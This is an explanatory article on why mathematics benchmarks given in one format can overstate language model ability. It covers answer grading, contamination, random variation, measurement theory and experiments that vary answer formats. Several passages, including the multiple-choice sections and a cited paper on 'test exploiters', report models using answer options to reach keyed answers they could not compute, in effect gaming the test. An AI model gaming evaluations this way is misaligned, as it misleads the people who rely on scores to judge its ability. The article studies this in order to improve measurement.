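# Why mathematics benchmarks in a single format can overstate what language models can do, and what tests in several formats show

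## What a mathematics benchmark measures and what a format is

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a procedure for scoring a language model's answers. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce text, so a benchmark works much like a written exam marked by software. Developers quote the percentage scores when they release a model, and readers take them as a measure of how much mathematics the model can do.

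Most benchmarks present each problem in only one form, so they don't test whether a model that solves a problem in that form can also solve it with different wording, notation or type of answer. Researchers study this by changing the form while keeping the mathematics the same.

### From problem to percentage

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is one underlying mathematical problem. An evaluator puts each item's text in a prompt, usually with an instruction about how to answer. In *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, the prompt tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result. After the model writes its solution, a program finds the box, ignores everything outside it, and compares the contents with a stored answer, the key. Each item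 scores one or zero, and accuracy is the share of presented questions that the model answers correctly.

Comparing a model's answer with the key is harder than it sounds because the same number can be written in many ways. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) requires its answer keys to give probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials from the highest power down. Its grading program also ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its unit, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Later evaluators have used other programs. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard on 500 problems from that dataset, uses another project's grader because the company found it much more reliable at reading answers in varied formats. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a text-matching rule to accept the obvious matches, then has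 a language model re-read every response that the rule could not confirm.

All the working drops out of the score. One sample on the MATH 500 page concerns the sum 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrites it as 3 plus three squared cotangents, evaluates those as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, and gives their total as 8. They add up to 9. The boxed answer is therefore 11 instead of 12, and the item earns exactly what an empty page would have earned. (Empty pages do occur. The scorer in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public library of test code, used to crash when a model ran out of room in mid-thought and returned nothing. Since a fix in May 2026 it marks such a response incorrect.)

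### The benchmarks in common use

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and the answer is a single number. MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and its answers can be fractions or expressions as well as numbers. Other benchmarks reuse the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with two fifteen-question papers a year. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes it very easy to check.

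Lean benchmarks grade a proof instead of a final answer, so they need no answer key and there is no boxed answer to extract. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The model receives a formal statement and has to supply the proof. The best known sets are miniF2F, with 488 statements at high-school competition level, and PutnamBench, with 672 problems from a contest for undergraduates. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) describes how one checking tool, Comparator, works. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the theorem in question and uses no axioms outside a permitted list, and then Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the proof itself. Some problems have existed for years both as final-answer questions and as formal statements, because part of miniF2F comes from MATH, as *Autoformalization with Large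 Language Models* (2022) points out.

The older benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too near the maximum to be told apart. In 2021 the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 6.9% on MATH, and they extrapolated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. By January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 96.4% on the 500-problem version. Vals AI has retired its leaderboards for that version and for AIME, on which the top score had reached 98.13%. On the 2026 AIME, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports 97% for GPT-5.5. The best result on miniF2F rose from 29.2% to 99.6% in four years, and according to Manrique and colleagues four systems have reported solving all of PutnamBench. GSM8K, the easiest of these benchmarks, has been saturated for longer.

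### One problem in six forms

A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, so its average speed is 72 km/h. An examiner could test a model on this in at least six ways.

| Form | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A train travels 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed in km/h? | 72 |
| Equation | Solve 2.5v = 180 for v. | 72 |
| Multiple choice | The story, with the options (A) 45, (B) 72, (C) 75, (D) 450 | B |
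| Reworded story | It takes a train two and a half hours to cover 180 km. Find its average speed in km/h. | 72 |
| New numbers | A train travels 161 km in 3.5 hours. What is its average speed in km/h? | 46 |
| Statement to prove | Prove that if v is a real number and 2.5v = 180, then v = 72. | A proof |

If the benchmark first published the story, the story is the item's original form and the other rows are variants of it. A format is any feature of how a problem is presented or answered that can change while the underlying problem stays the same. The six rows do not all differ in format in this sense, and treating them as if they did causes much of the confusion about results in this field.

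The reworded story changes only the presentation. The key is still 72, and the solver has the same work to do. A careless rewording can add work, however. If the train leaves at noon and arrives at half past two, the solver must also subtract clock times. The equation keeps the key too and counts as a change of notation, but it removes part of the work, because the solver no longer has to see that speed multiplied by time gives distance. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) puts word problems, which combine reading with calculation, on a different level of mathematical reasoning from the manipulation of equations. A model that solves the equation but fails the story may well have a problem with reading, not just a sensitivity to notation.

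Multiple choice keeps the same story but changes the answer format. A blind guess is right one time in four, compared with one in a thousand on AIME. The solver can also work backwards, multiplying each option by 2.5 until one gives 180. Format also includes smaller details of the instructions. The prompt in *MathArena* (2025) specified that an AIME answer is an integer between 0 and 999, and the Vals AI prompt did not, so two published AIME scores can come from slightly different formats. Formats also differ in whether the model may write out its working. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters that scored 5.2% on GSM8K when it gave only the answer and 20.6% when it wrote the solution first. In the same year, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when they produced steps before answering. The effect of a format therefore appears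 to depend on the model and the problems.

Changing the numbers in a problem requires computing a new answer and can also change the difficulty. If the train took 2 hours instead of 2.5, the division would be easier, and a model that got only that version right might be weak at dividing by decimals. Researchers often produce such variants from a template, a problem with blanks for names and numbers. GSM8K deliberately avoided templates, because near-copies of the training problems would be a poor test of whether a model can solve new ones. GSM-Symbolic, a later benchmark, turned GSM8K questions into templates to test whether success on one set of numbers extends to others.

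The last row of the table changes the task. It gives away the number and asks for a justification. In Lean the statement might look like this:

```lean
theorem train_speed (v : ℝ) (h : 5 / 2 * v = 180) : v = 72 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks where the proof should go. Here `linarith`, a routine for linear arithmetic in Lean's mathematical library, can fill that gap. The model has to call the routine correctly, but it doesn't have to divide anything. A model could fail this row and still answer the story problem correctly every time, or the reverse.

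Comparisons across tasks can also mislead when the items differ. In the May 2026 results of *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 74% on ArXivMath, which asks for final answers to research-level questions, and 17% on ArXivLean, which asks for Lean proofs of research-level statements. Both sets draw on recent papers but contain different problems. A format gap is the difference in one model's accuracy between two formats of the same items, so this 57-point difference is not a format gap. It may be due partly to Lean and partly to harder theorems, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

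### From a score to an ability

Someone who reads that a model scored 97% on AIME tends to infer, without noticing, that because the model answered these problems correctly in this form, it can do this kind of mathematics. Specialists in testing use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A score can overstate or understate that ability.

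A benchmark score overstates a model's ability when right answers come from something other than that ability. Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the correct final number by flawed reasoning, and these get full marks if only the number is checked. A model can also get full marks on a multiple-choice question by eliminating options. Occasionally the marking software accepts wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such software, mentions a program that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. The most important case for formats is a model whose success depends on a problem's original wording. If it gets 72 from the story and a different answer from the reworded story, it still receives full credit on a benchmark that contains only the original.

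A benchmark score understates a model's ability when the model loses marks it should have received. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics tests, sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors. Only model errors, where the model is wrong, are evidence about the model. In a grader error, the software rejects a correct answer, and in a benchmark error, the question or its answer key is defective.

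Grader errors are common. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* gives an example in which the old software found no answer in a response ending with a boxed 5 followed by the word "cars". *Checking the Checkers* reports that one rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) and no false positives on MATH-500. The largest failure of this sort appears in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), where the software could not extract an answer from 97.99% of one small model's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones, and counted these failures as errors. The paper defends this by arguing that following an instruction in Korean depends partly on ability in Korean, which is a fair reason to lower a language score but a poor reason to lower a mathematics score. A better extraction procedure later brought the failure rate below 15%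 for every model.

Defective questions cause similar problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. In its comparison, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second from the top afterward.

Marking errors matter more when a researcher compares formats, because a new format often changes how the model writes its answer. A model may well box "72" when a problem is written as a story and "v = 72" when the same problem is written as an equation. If the checker rejects the longer answer, measured accuracy will drop even though the model solved the problem both times.

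### Contamination and chance

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can also make a score fall sharply when the form changes. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and listed scores inflated by contamination among the main problems. MATH has been public since 2021, and Vals AI itself says that models may have trained on the test questions. A model that has memorised the sentence about the train can return 72 without dividing, and then fail when the numbers change. Memorisation of a particular text causes this failure, though it looks like sensitivity to format.

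Researchers can isolate contamination by keeping a benchmark's format and replacing its problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K on human solve rate, number of steps and answer size. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. The fall tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation. Many models, especially the strongest, showed little sign of it. Researchers can isolate format sensitivity by writing a problem that no model can have seen and comparing results when it is presented in two forms. An experiment that only rewords old public problems cannot separate contamination from format sensitivity.

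Scores can also differ by chance. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the answer 72 on one run and 75 on the next. Evaluators can usually reduce this randomness, but not in some reasoning models. The uncertainty in a score is large when a benchmark has few problems. In the results that Inspect Evals published for the thirty problems of AIME 2026, GPT-5 nano got 76.67%, or 23 right, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. If someone reworded all thirty problems and the model then got 21 right, the drop could easily be due to chance.

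Repeated runs help with part of this. MathArena averages four runs per model, and Vals AI ran each AIME paper eight times. *AMO-Bench* (2025), a set of hard competition problems, found that model rankings rarely changed once it averaged 32 attempts. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of luck, but thirty problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Repeated runs of the original form also show how much results vary by chance, and any claim about format needs that baseline. If two answers in thirty change between runs with the same prompt, then two changed answers after a rewording are no evidence that the wording mattered.

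## Measurement theory: what a score from one format can support

Psychologists also found, in tests of people, that scores for one trait often differed when the method of testing changed. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, researchers worked out which conclusions a single score can support. Evaluators of language models have recently begun to use that work.

### Validity belongs to an inference

An employer who uses a test with blocks to predict job performance can check the test by seeing whether high scorers do the job well. Nobody can check a test of anxiety or mathematical ability so directly, because no outside measurement fully captures either one. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea of construct validity for such cases. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Under their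 approach, the investigator states what the test supposedly measures, works out what else should then be true, and looks for other explanations of the scores.

People draw several inferences from one score. If a model scores 90% on GSM8K, someone might infer that it would get about 90% on the same questions tomorrow, on new questions in the same style, or on the same kind of problem in another notation. Repeating the test would support the first inference, and new questions, as in GSM1k, would support the second. Only a test in another notation would support the third. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. As Executive Gov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized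 accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. If all those questions share a format, generalized accuracy covers only that format.

In several of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores depend partly on the form of the test. On one test of spatial ability, scores varied partly because some people tended to mark many figures as similar. On a test of interpreting data, scores depended on reasoning and on how readily people chose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question. If students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score does not show that they are weak at mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl take another example from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises test scores but not performance in school, the test is a poor measure of what school requires. A language model trained on many boxed-answer competition problems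 is much like a coached pupil. Its gains are evidence of mathematical ability to the extent that they carry over to problems in other forms.

### Method variance

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Scores vary partly because people differ in the trait and partly because they respond differently to the method (method variance). They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Running an AIME paper eight times with one prompt, as Vals AI did, therefore tests only reliability.

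In a multitrait-multimethod study, researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by word association, so the method mattered far more than the trait. Anyone who saw only the peer ratings would have found them consistent and had no reason to suspect a problem.

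Scores from a benchmark with one format depend on both the mathematics and the format, and no analysis of those scores alone can separate the two. Leaderboards that combine many benchmarks do not fully solve this, because each benchmark usually has its own subject and its own format. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that answers to different questions stayed correlated even after they accounted for general ability and for ability specific to each benchmark. Information about who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture did. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the usual statistical methods for extracting abilities from such scores mostly recover model size.

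Benchmark designers rarely examine these questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 21.1% required a structured output format such as JSON, which can be hard for a model to produce whatever the subject. The percentages are approximate because the coding took judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model's command of the output format separately. They also recommend including questions in several phrasings, which exams for people hardly ever do.

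### Why more questions do not help

Generalizability theory quantifies the problem. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the standard account of the theory in a 1972 book. Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote and summarise that account in *Generalizability Theory*. A decision maker almost never cares about the particular questions, examiner and day that produced a score, because others would have served equally well. The ideal figure would be the person's average over all the observations the decision maker would accept, which the theory calls the universe score. Each condition that could have been different, such as the examiner, is called a facet and is a possible source of error.

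In one study that Shavelson and Webb describe, two interviewers each spoke to twenty survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from interviewers getting different information out of different survivors was 1.82. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between people. It was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. With one interviewer, even an unlimited number of raters could not have raised the coefficient above 1.84/(1.84 + 1.82), or 0.50, because every rater would have been working from the same interviews.

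A mathematics benchmark has items where this study has raters and formats where it has interviewers. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, worked out the general case with two facets. It applies when an evaluator gives one model every item in every format. Each result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is then a sum of four parts:

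result = universe score + item effect + format effect + interaction

The item effect is how much easier than average this item is for the model, and the format effect is how much easier than average this format is. The interaction is whatever is left over, including luck and any effect that a format has on one item but not on others. Suppose that the effects are independent and average zero over all acceptable items and formats. The evaluator averages the results over N items and F formats. The item effects are N separate draws, so averaging divides their variance by N. The interactions are N × F separate draws, so averaging divides theirs by N × F. But there are only F format effects, and every item in a format shares the same one. Averaging over more items leaves it exactly as it was. The variance of the mean score around the universe score is therefore

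error variance = (format variance)/F + (item variance)/N + (interaction variance)/(N × F)

Only more formats can shrink the first term.

For example, suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across formats, which is a variance of 0.0025. If the model is right about 80% of the time, single results have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Assume about 0.12 of that comes from differences between items and 0.04 from interaction and luck.

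| Design | Answers to collect | Format term | Other terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one format | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00016 | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 items, one format | 100,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0000016 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 items, four formats | 4,000 | 0.000625 | 0.00013 | 2.7 points |
| 250 items, four formats | 1,000 | 0.000625 | 0.00052 | 3.4 points |

Increasing the number of items a hundredfold reduces the standard error by 0.2 points, while spreading the original 1,000 answers over four formats reduces it by 1.8 points. An evaluator who used one format and accounted only for item sampling would report a standard error of 1.3 points, a quarter of the true figure. On a benchmark with only thirty items, such as AIME, the other terms come to about 0.0053, twice the format term, so the small number of problems is a larger source of error than the single format.

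Bigger samples can make the reported uncertainty more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had language models judge pairs of chatbot answers and computed 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the correct value only 78% of the time, less often than with 100. As the data grew, the intervals narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average he wanted to estimate.

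Format effects matter less to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. If a format lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison is distorted when a format hurts one model more than the other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the same algebra to judge models instead of formats. Adding questions can raise the generalizability coefficient only up to a limit, which depends on the conditions the evaluator allows. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, that limit was 0.60 with a single judge. It rose to 0.80 when the panel was restricted to six current judge models, and to 0.99 when judges chose between two answers instead of giving each a mark.

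### How large the format term is

The 5 points in the example are an assumption, and published estimates of the effect of prompts look contradictory. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions of existing benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, padding and rewording. It attributes up to half of the variance in a model's results to such changes. Messing found that prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three common families of prompts as a sample from a larger set, and also argues that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources.

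The percentages from Romanou and colleagues and from Messing are shares of different totals. *Brittlebench* divides up the variation among single answers. If a typo makes the model fail one item and solve another, both changes count, although they cancel in the mean. Messing divides up the uncertainty of the mean score, where such changes almost vanish because the formula divides them by N × F. Unlike *Brittlebench*, he varied the instructions and left the questions unchanged. His figure is the relevant one for judging whether a benchmark percentage is off, while the *Brittlebench* figure is more relevant to whether a particular answer would change if the question had a typo.

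Estimates also depend heavily on which formats the evaluator counts as acceptable. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the software cut them off. He excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have been 70% instead of 2.7%.

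The formula's weakest assumption is that the formats are a random sample. Researchers choose formats that are convenient or that they expect to cause trouble, and nobody has a list of all formats to draw from. The psychologist Jane Loevinger made this objection to test theory in 1965, arguing that experts select test items and that sampling cannot be random without some catalogue of the population. Shavelson and Webb answer that conditions can count as random if they are exchangeable, meaning that the investigator would have been equally willing to use others in their place. Five rewordings of a story problem probably meet that standard, but a story problem, a multiple-choice question and a Lean proof do not. An average over those three would not describe any task that anyone cares about. For cases like this, Shavelson and Webb suggest reporting each condition separately as well as the average.

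A handful of formats is also too few to estimate format variance well. In simulations that Shavelson and Webb review, stable estimates for a facet required at least eight conditions. With fewer conditions, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) could not estimate reliability precisely. It ran each of five models on four safety benchmarks inside four kinds of surrounding software, and its 95% interval for the reliability of the combined score ran from 0 to 0.88. Averaging over four formats will usually bring a score closer to the universe score than using one, but four formats give only a rough idea of how far a score in another format might be from it.

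### Why the error tends upward

The format behind a published score is not chosen at random, and there are several reasons to expect it to overstate what the model can do. Random format effects would raise scores as often as they lowered them.

Multiple-choice options give a model information about the answer. A model that can solve 60% of the items and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 70%. Contamination also raises scores, since a public benchmark's original wording is the version most likely to be in the training data.

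Developers can also try several formats and report the best score. Messing gives the expected gain as the standard deviation of the measurement noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With the 5-point spread used above, the best of four formats would on average beat the model's true mean by 5.1 points, and the best of ten by 7.7. Adjusting a prompt until the model "works properly" has the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The best-documented case involves versions of a model instead of formats. Before Llama 4 launched, 27 private variants went through Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, and only the top score became public. Messing estimated what a developer could gain from 27 attempts if a language model did the voting. With one model as judge and one prompt, the gain was 56 points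 on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32.

A score understates a model's ability when the format gets in the way of mathematics the model can do. Messing's cut-off responses are one example, and answers that the marking software fails to extract are another. Bean and colleagues note that complicated instructions can hurt weaker models disproportionately, so a benchmark may understate their ability more than that of stronger models. The original wording can also be an obstacle. Romanou and colleagues had a language model reword questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways. On average, Llama 3.1 70B scored as well with the least successful rewording as with the original, and about 2.4 points higher with the most successful. The researchers suggest that the rewording may standardise the language and so make the questions easier.

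The upward pressures on scores are probably stronger for a famous benchmark that developers use in announcements, and the downward ones for a new benchmark with an unusual answer format and untested software. Any particular score may not follow this pattern.

### Two ways to find a format effect that is not there

Two natural ways to summarise results from several formats are easy to misread. All-forms accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly in every form shown. The flip rate is, among items answered correctly in the original form, the share answered wrongly in at least one variant.

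All-forms accuracy falls as the number of forms rises, even if no form is harder than another. If a model scores 96% in each of six forms and its errors are independent, it will get all six right on 0.96⁶, or 78%, of the items. At 90% per form, the figure is 0.90⁶, or 53%. A 6-point difference between two models therefore becomes a 25-point difference, even though format has no effect on either model's accuracy.

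Errors are seldom independent, which makes the right baseline hard to guess. If a model that averages 90% always fails the same tenth of the items, its all-forms accuracy is 90%. If it always solves half of the items and solves the other half 80% of the time, the figure is 63%. Both results are possible with no format effect. The baseline can be measured by running the original form six times and counting the items that the model gets right every time, and only a shortfall from that count is evidence of a format effect.

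The flip rate has a different fault, which comes from selecting items that the model has already solved once. If a model always solves half of the items and solves the other half 60% of the time, in any format, it scores 80% on the original form. Of the items it solved, 37.5% come from the half it solves only some of the time. When a researcher presents the solved items in a new form, the model fails 40% of that group, which is 15% of all the solved items. The researcher could report that 15% of the model's correct answers "collapsed" when the wording changed, but repeating the original wording would have produced the same 15%. With six variants instead of one, the flip rate would be 36% if failing any variant counted as a flip.

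The calculation leaves out the items that the model failed at first. On a new attempt, the model would solve 60% of those, which is 12% of the whole benchmark. The losses are also 12% (15% of 80%), so accuracy remains 80%. A paired comparison, which uses the same items in both forms, avoids this error if it counts changes in both directions. If many more items go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the new form is harder for the model.

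A variance analysis based on single runs would also be misleading for the same mixture of items. The average variance within an item is 0.12 and the total is 0.16, so 75% of the variance would look like sensitivity to prompts. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the changes themselves.

### Equivalent problems need not be equally hard

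Even a real format gap, measured against a proper baseline, may not indicate a defect in the model. Two logically equivalent problems can differ in difficulty, so a model may solve the easier one and fail the harder one.

Logical equivalence guarantees almost nothing about difficulty. Given the axioms of mathematics, every theorem implies every other, so 2 + 2 = 4 is logically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Problems that match much more closely can still differ in difficulty. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the players write the numbers in a square with rows 8 1 6, 3 5 7 and 4 9 2, the winning triples are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals, and the game is noughts and crosses. People who never lose on the grid can easily lose with the numbers, because they have to find by addition the lines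 they could see on the grid. Those losses would be weak evidence that they had never understood noughts and crosses.

The equivalence checks in experiments on models usually don't rule out this possibility. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. Their reviewers, mostly a language model with some human experts, found that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information. This is good evidence that the questions remained answerable, but it doesn't show that they remained equally easy. Testing them on people wouldn't show this either, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. Most readers barely notice a typo or a stray space, yet the most damaging change of this sort lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points across six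 benchmarks.

A gap between a model's scores on two formats does not by itself show that the model got its original answers by recognising the wording, since the new format may require more work. An evaluator can often measure that extra work separately. If the variant uses an unfamiliar notation, the evaluator can ask the model to rewrite the problem in the usual notation without solving it. A model that cannot do this has a problem with the notation. If it translates correctly and solves the original problem but still fails the variant, it has trouble combining the two steps.

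The objection is a much weaker defense of a broad claim based on one format. The claim that a model can solve school algebra "however it is put" covers the harder presentations, so failures on them count against it. They don't count against the narrower claim that the model can solve equations in standard notation. Campbell and Fiske made the corresponding point about people when they argued that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester means to measure, and that one tester may want to remove a response habit that another wants to study.

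## Experiments that change how the answer is given and scored

Rewording a problem can accidentally turn it into a different problem. Experimenters avoid that risk by keeping the question the same and changing only the type of answer required, such as a letter, a number, a program or a filled-in form. They can also keep the model's responses and score them differently. Multiple choice is the most studied case.

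### What a list of options gives away

A multiple-choice question might ask for the speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, with the options 45, 72, 75 and 450 km/h. Besides guessing blindly or working backwards from the options, a model can estimate that covering 180 km in two to three hours requires a speed between 60 and 90 km/h, rule out 45 and 450, and guess between the other two. If it makes a division error and gets 71.6, it can choose 72 as the nearest option. If it gets 110, it can detect the mistake because no option is close, whereas on an open question it would have submitted 110.

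Models use the list of options to check their work. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by solving it as if it had no options. When the result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one at a time. This makes their responses longer than they are for the same questions without options.

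Examiners have a standard correction for blind guessing. Suppose that a model solves a share s of the items and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/m

and solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes 60%, and an accuracy of 25% becomes zero.

The correction is exact only if the model guesses blindly on every item it cannot solve. A model that solves 60% of the items and can always eliminate two of the four options on the others will score 80%, which the formula reduces only to 73%. If it can work backwards from the options every time, it will score 100%, and the formula will leave that score unchanged. The formula can also subtract too much. People who write options often base the wrong ones on common mistakes (450 is what a student gets by multiplying 180 by 2.5), and a model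 that makes the same mistake will choose that option instead of guessing. If this happened on every unsolved item, the model would score 60% and the formula would cut that to 47%. Because the formula can be wrong in either direction, an evaluator who wants to know what a model would score without options has to test it without them.

### The same calculations with and without options

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, compared answer formats on 670 calculation problems from AtmosSci-Bench, an older set by other researchers with 67 templates and ten sets of numbers for each. They also built a separate benchmark, AtmosCoder-Bench, in which a model answers textbook problems about the atmosphere by writing a program. Both sets of problems come from environmental science and require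 some knowledge of physics as well as calculation, so the results may not carry over exactly to mathematics.

In one condition the model saw four options and returned a letter. In the other it saw no options and had to write a Python function, which the researchers ran and marked correct if the result was within 5% of the answer key. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash in both conditions. For three older models they ran only the Python condition and took the multiple-choice scores from the paper that introduced AtmosSci-Bench.

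Multiple-choice scores may exceed computed-answer scores even if the model doesn't use the options to find its answer, because the 5% tolerance for computed answers may be too strict and some correct multiple-choice answers may be lucky guesses. The table therefore uses a 20% tolerance for computed answers and corrects the multiple-choice scores for chance.

| Model | Options, raw | Options, corrected | Computed, within 20% | Gap in points |
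|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

The looser tolerance made little difference, adding at most 3.4 points to any model's score. The format also changed which model scored higher. DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points when both chose a lettered option and lost to it by 7 when both computed the answer.

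Faulty answer keys made the gap much larger. Ran and colleagues had two models audit every template and two others solve it without seeing the key, then checked the suspect templates by hand. They judged 19 of the 67 templates defective. Without those templates, the corrected gap fell to 15.5 points for Gemini, 12.1 for GPT-5.5 and 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash, the three models with the necessary data. The paper's headline range of 12 to 39 points combines the smallest gap on the cleaned set with the largest on the full set. The cleaned range, 12 to 27 points, is the better estimate of how much the answer options contributed.

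The defective templates also show how answer options can hide a benchmark's errors. Subtracting the cleaned totals from the full ones gives results for the 190 questions with suspect keys. Gemini's program matched the key on only about 14% of these, yet Gemini chose the keyed letter on about 89%. The written responses suggest how this happens. On problems where a model's program was far off, its multiple-choice response often reached the same wrong value and then selected the nearest option, sometimes noting that the value was not listed. A model can do the same when its value is right and the key is wrong.

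Part of the remaining gap may come from differences between the two conditions. Writing a working program is an extra task, though probably a minor one for strong models. On AtmosCoder-Bench's 436 problems, each of six model setups had prose and code scores within about 3 points of each other. Marking is a more serious concern. Some problems ask for several quantities. In multiple choice, a single letter covers them all, while a program has to get every one right, so the program condition would be stricter even if no model exploited the options.

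Changing the question itself had much less effect. Ran and colleagues reworded their own 436 problems and, separately, gave new numbers to the 346 that allowed it. Neither change significantly shifted the score of any of the sixteen setups they tested, although the experiment could have missed a shift of less than about two points.

### Seeing the options before or after the reasoning

Whether a model reasons before or after seeing the answer options also matters. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The multiple-choice versions of those two used wrong answers that 60 other models had produced. In one condition, the model saw the options and then reasoned. In another, it never saw them. In a third, it reasoned first, then saw the options and had to reply at once with a single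 letter.

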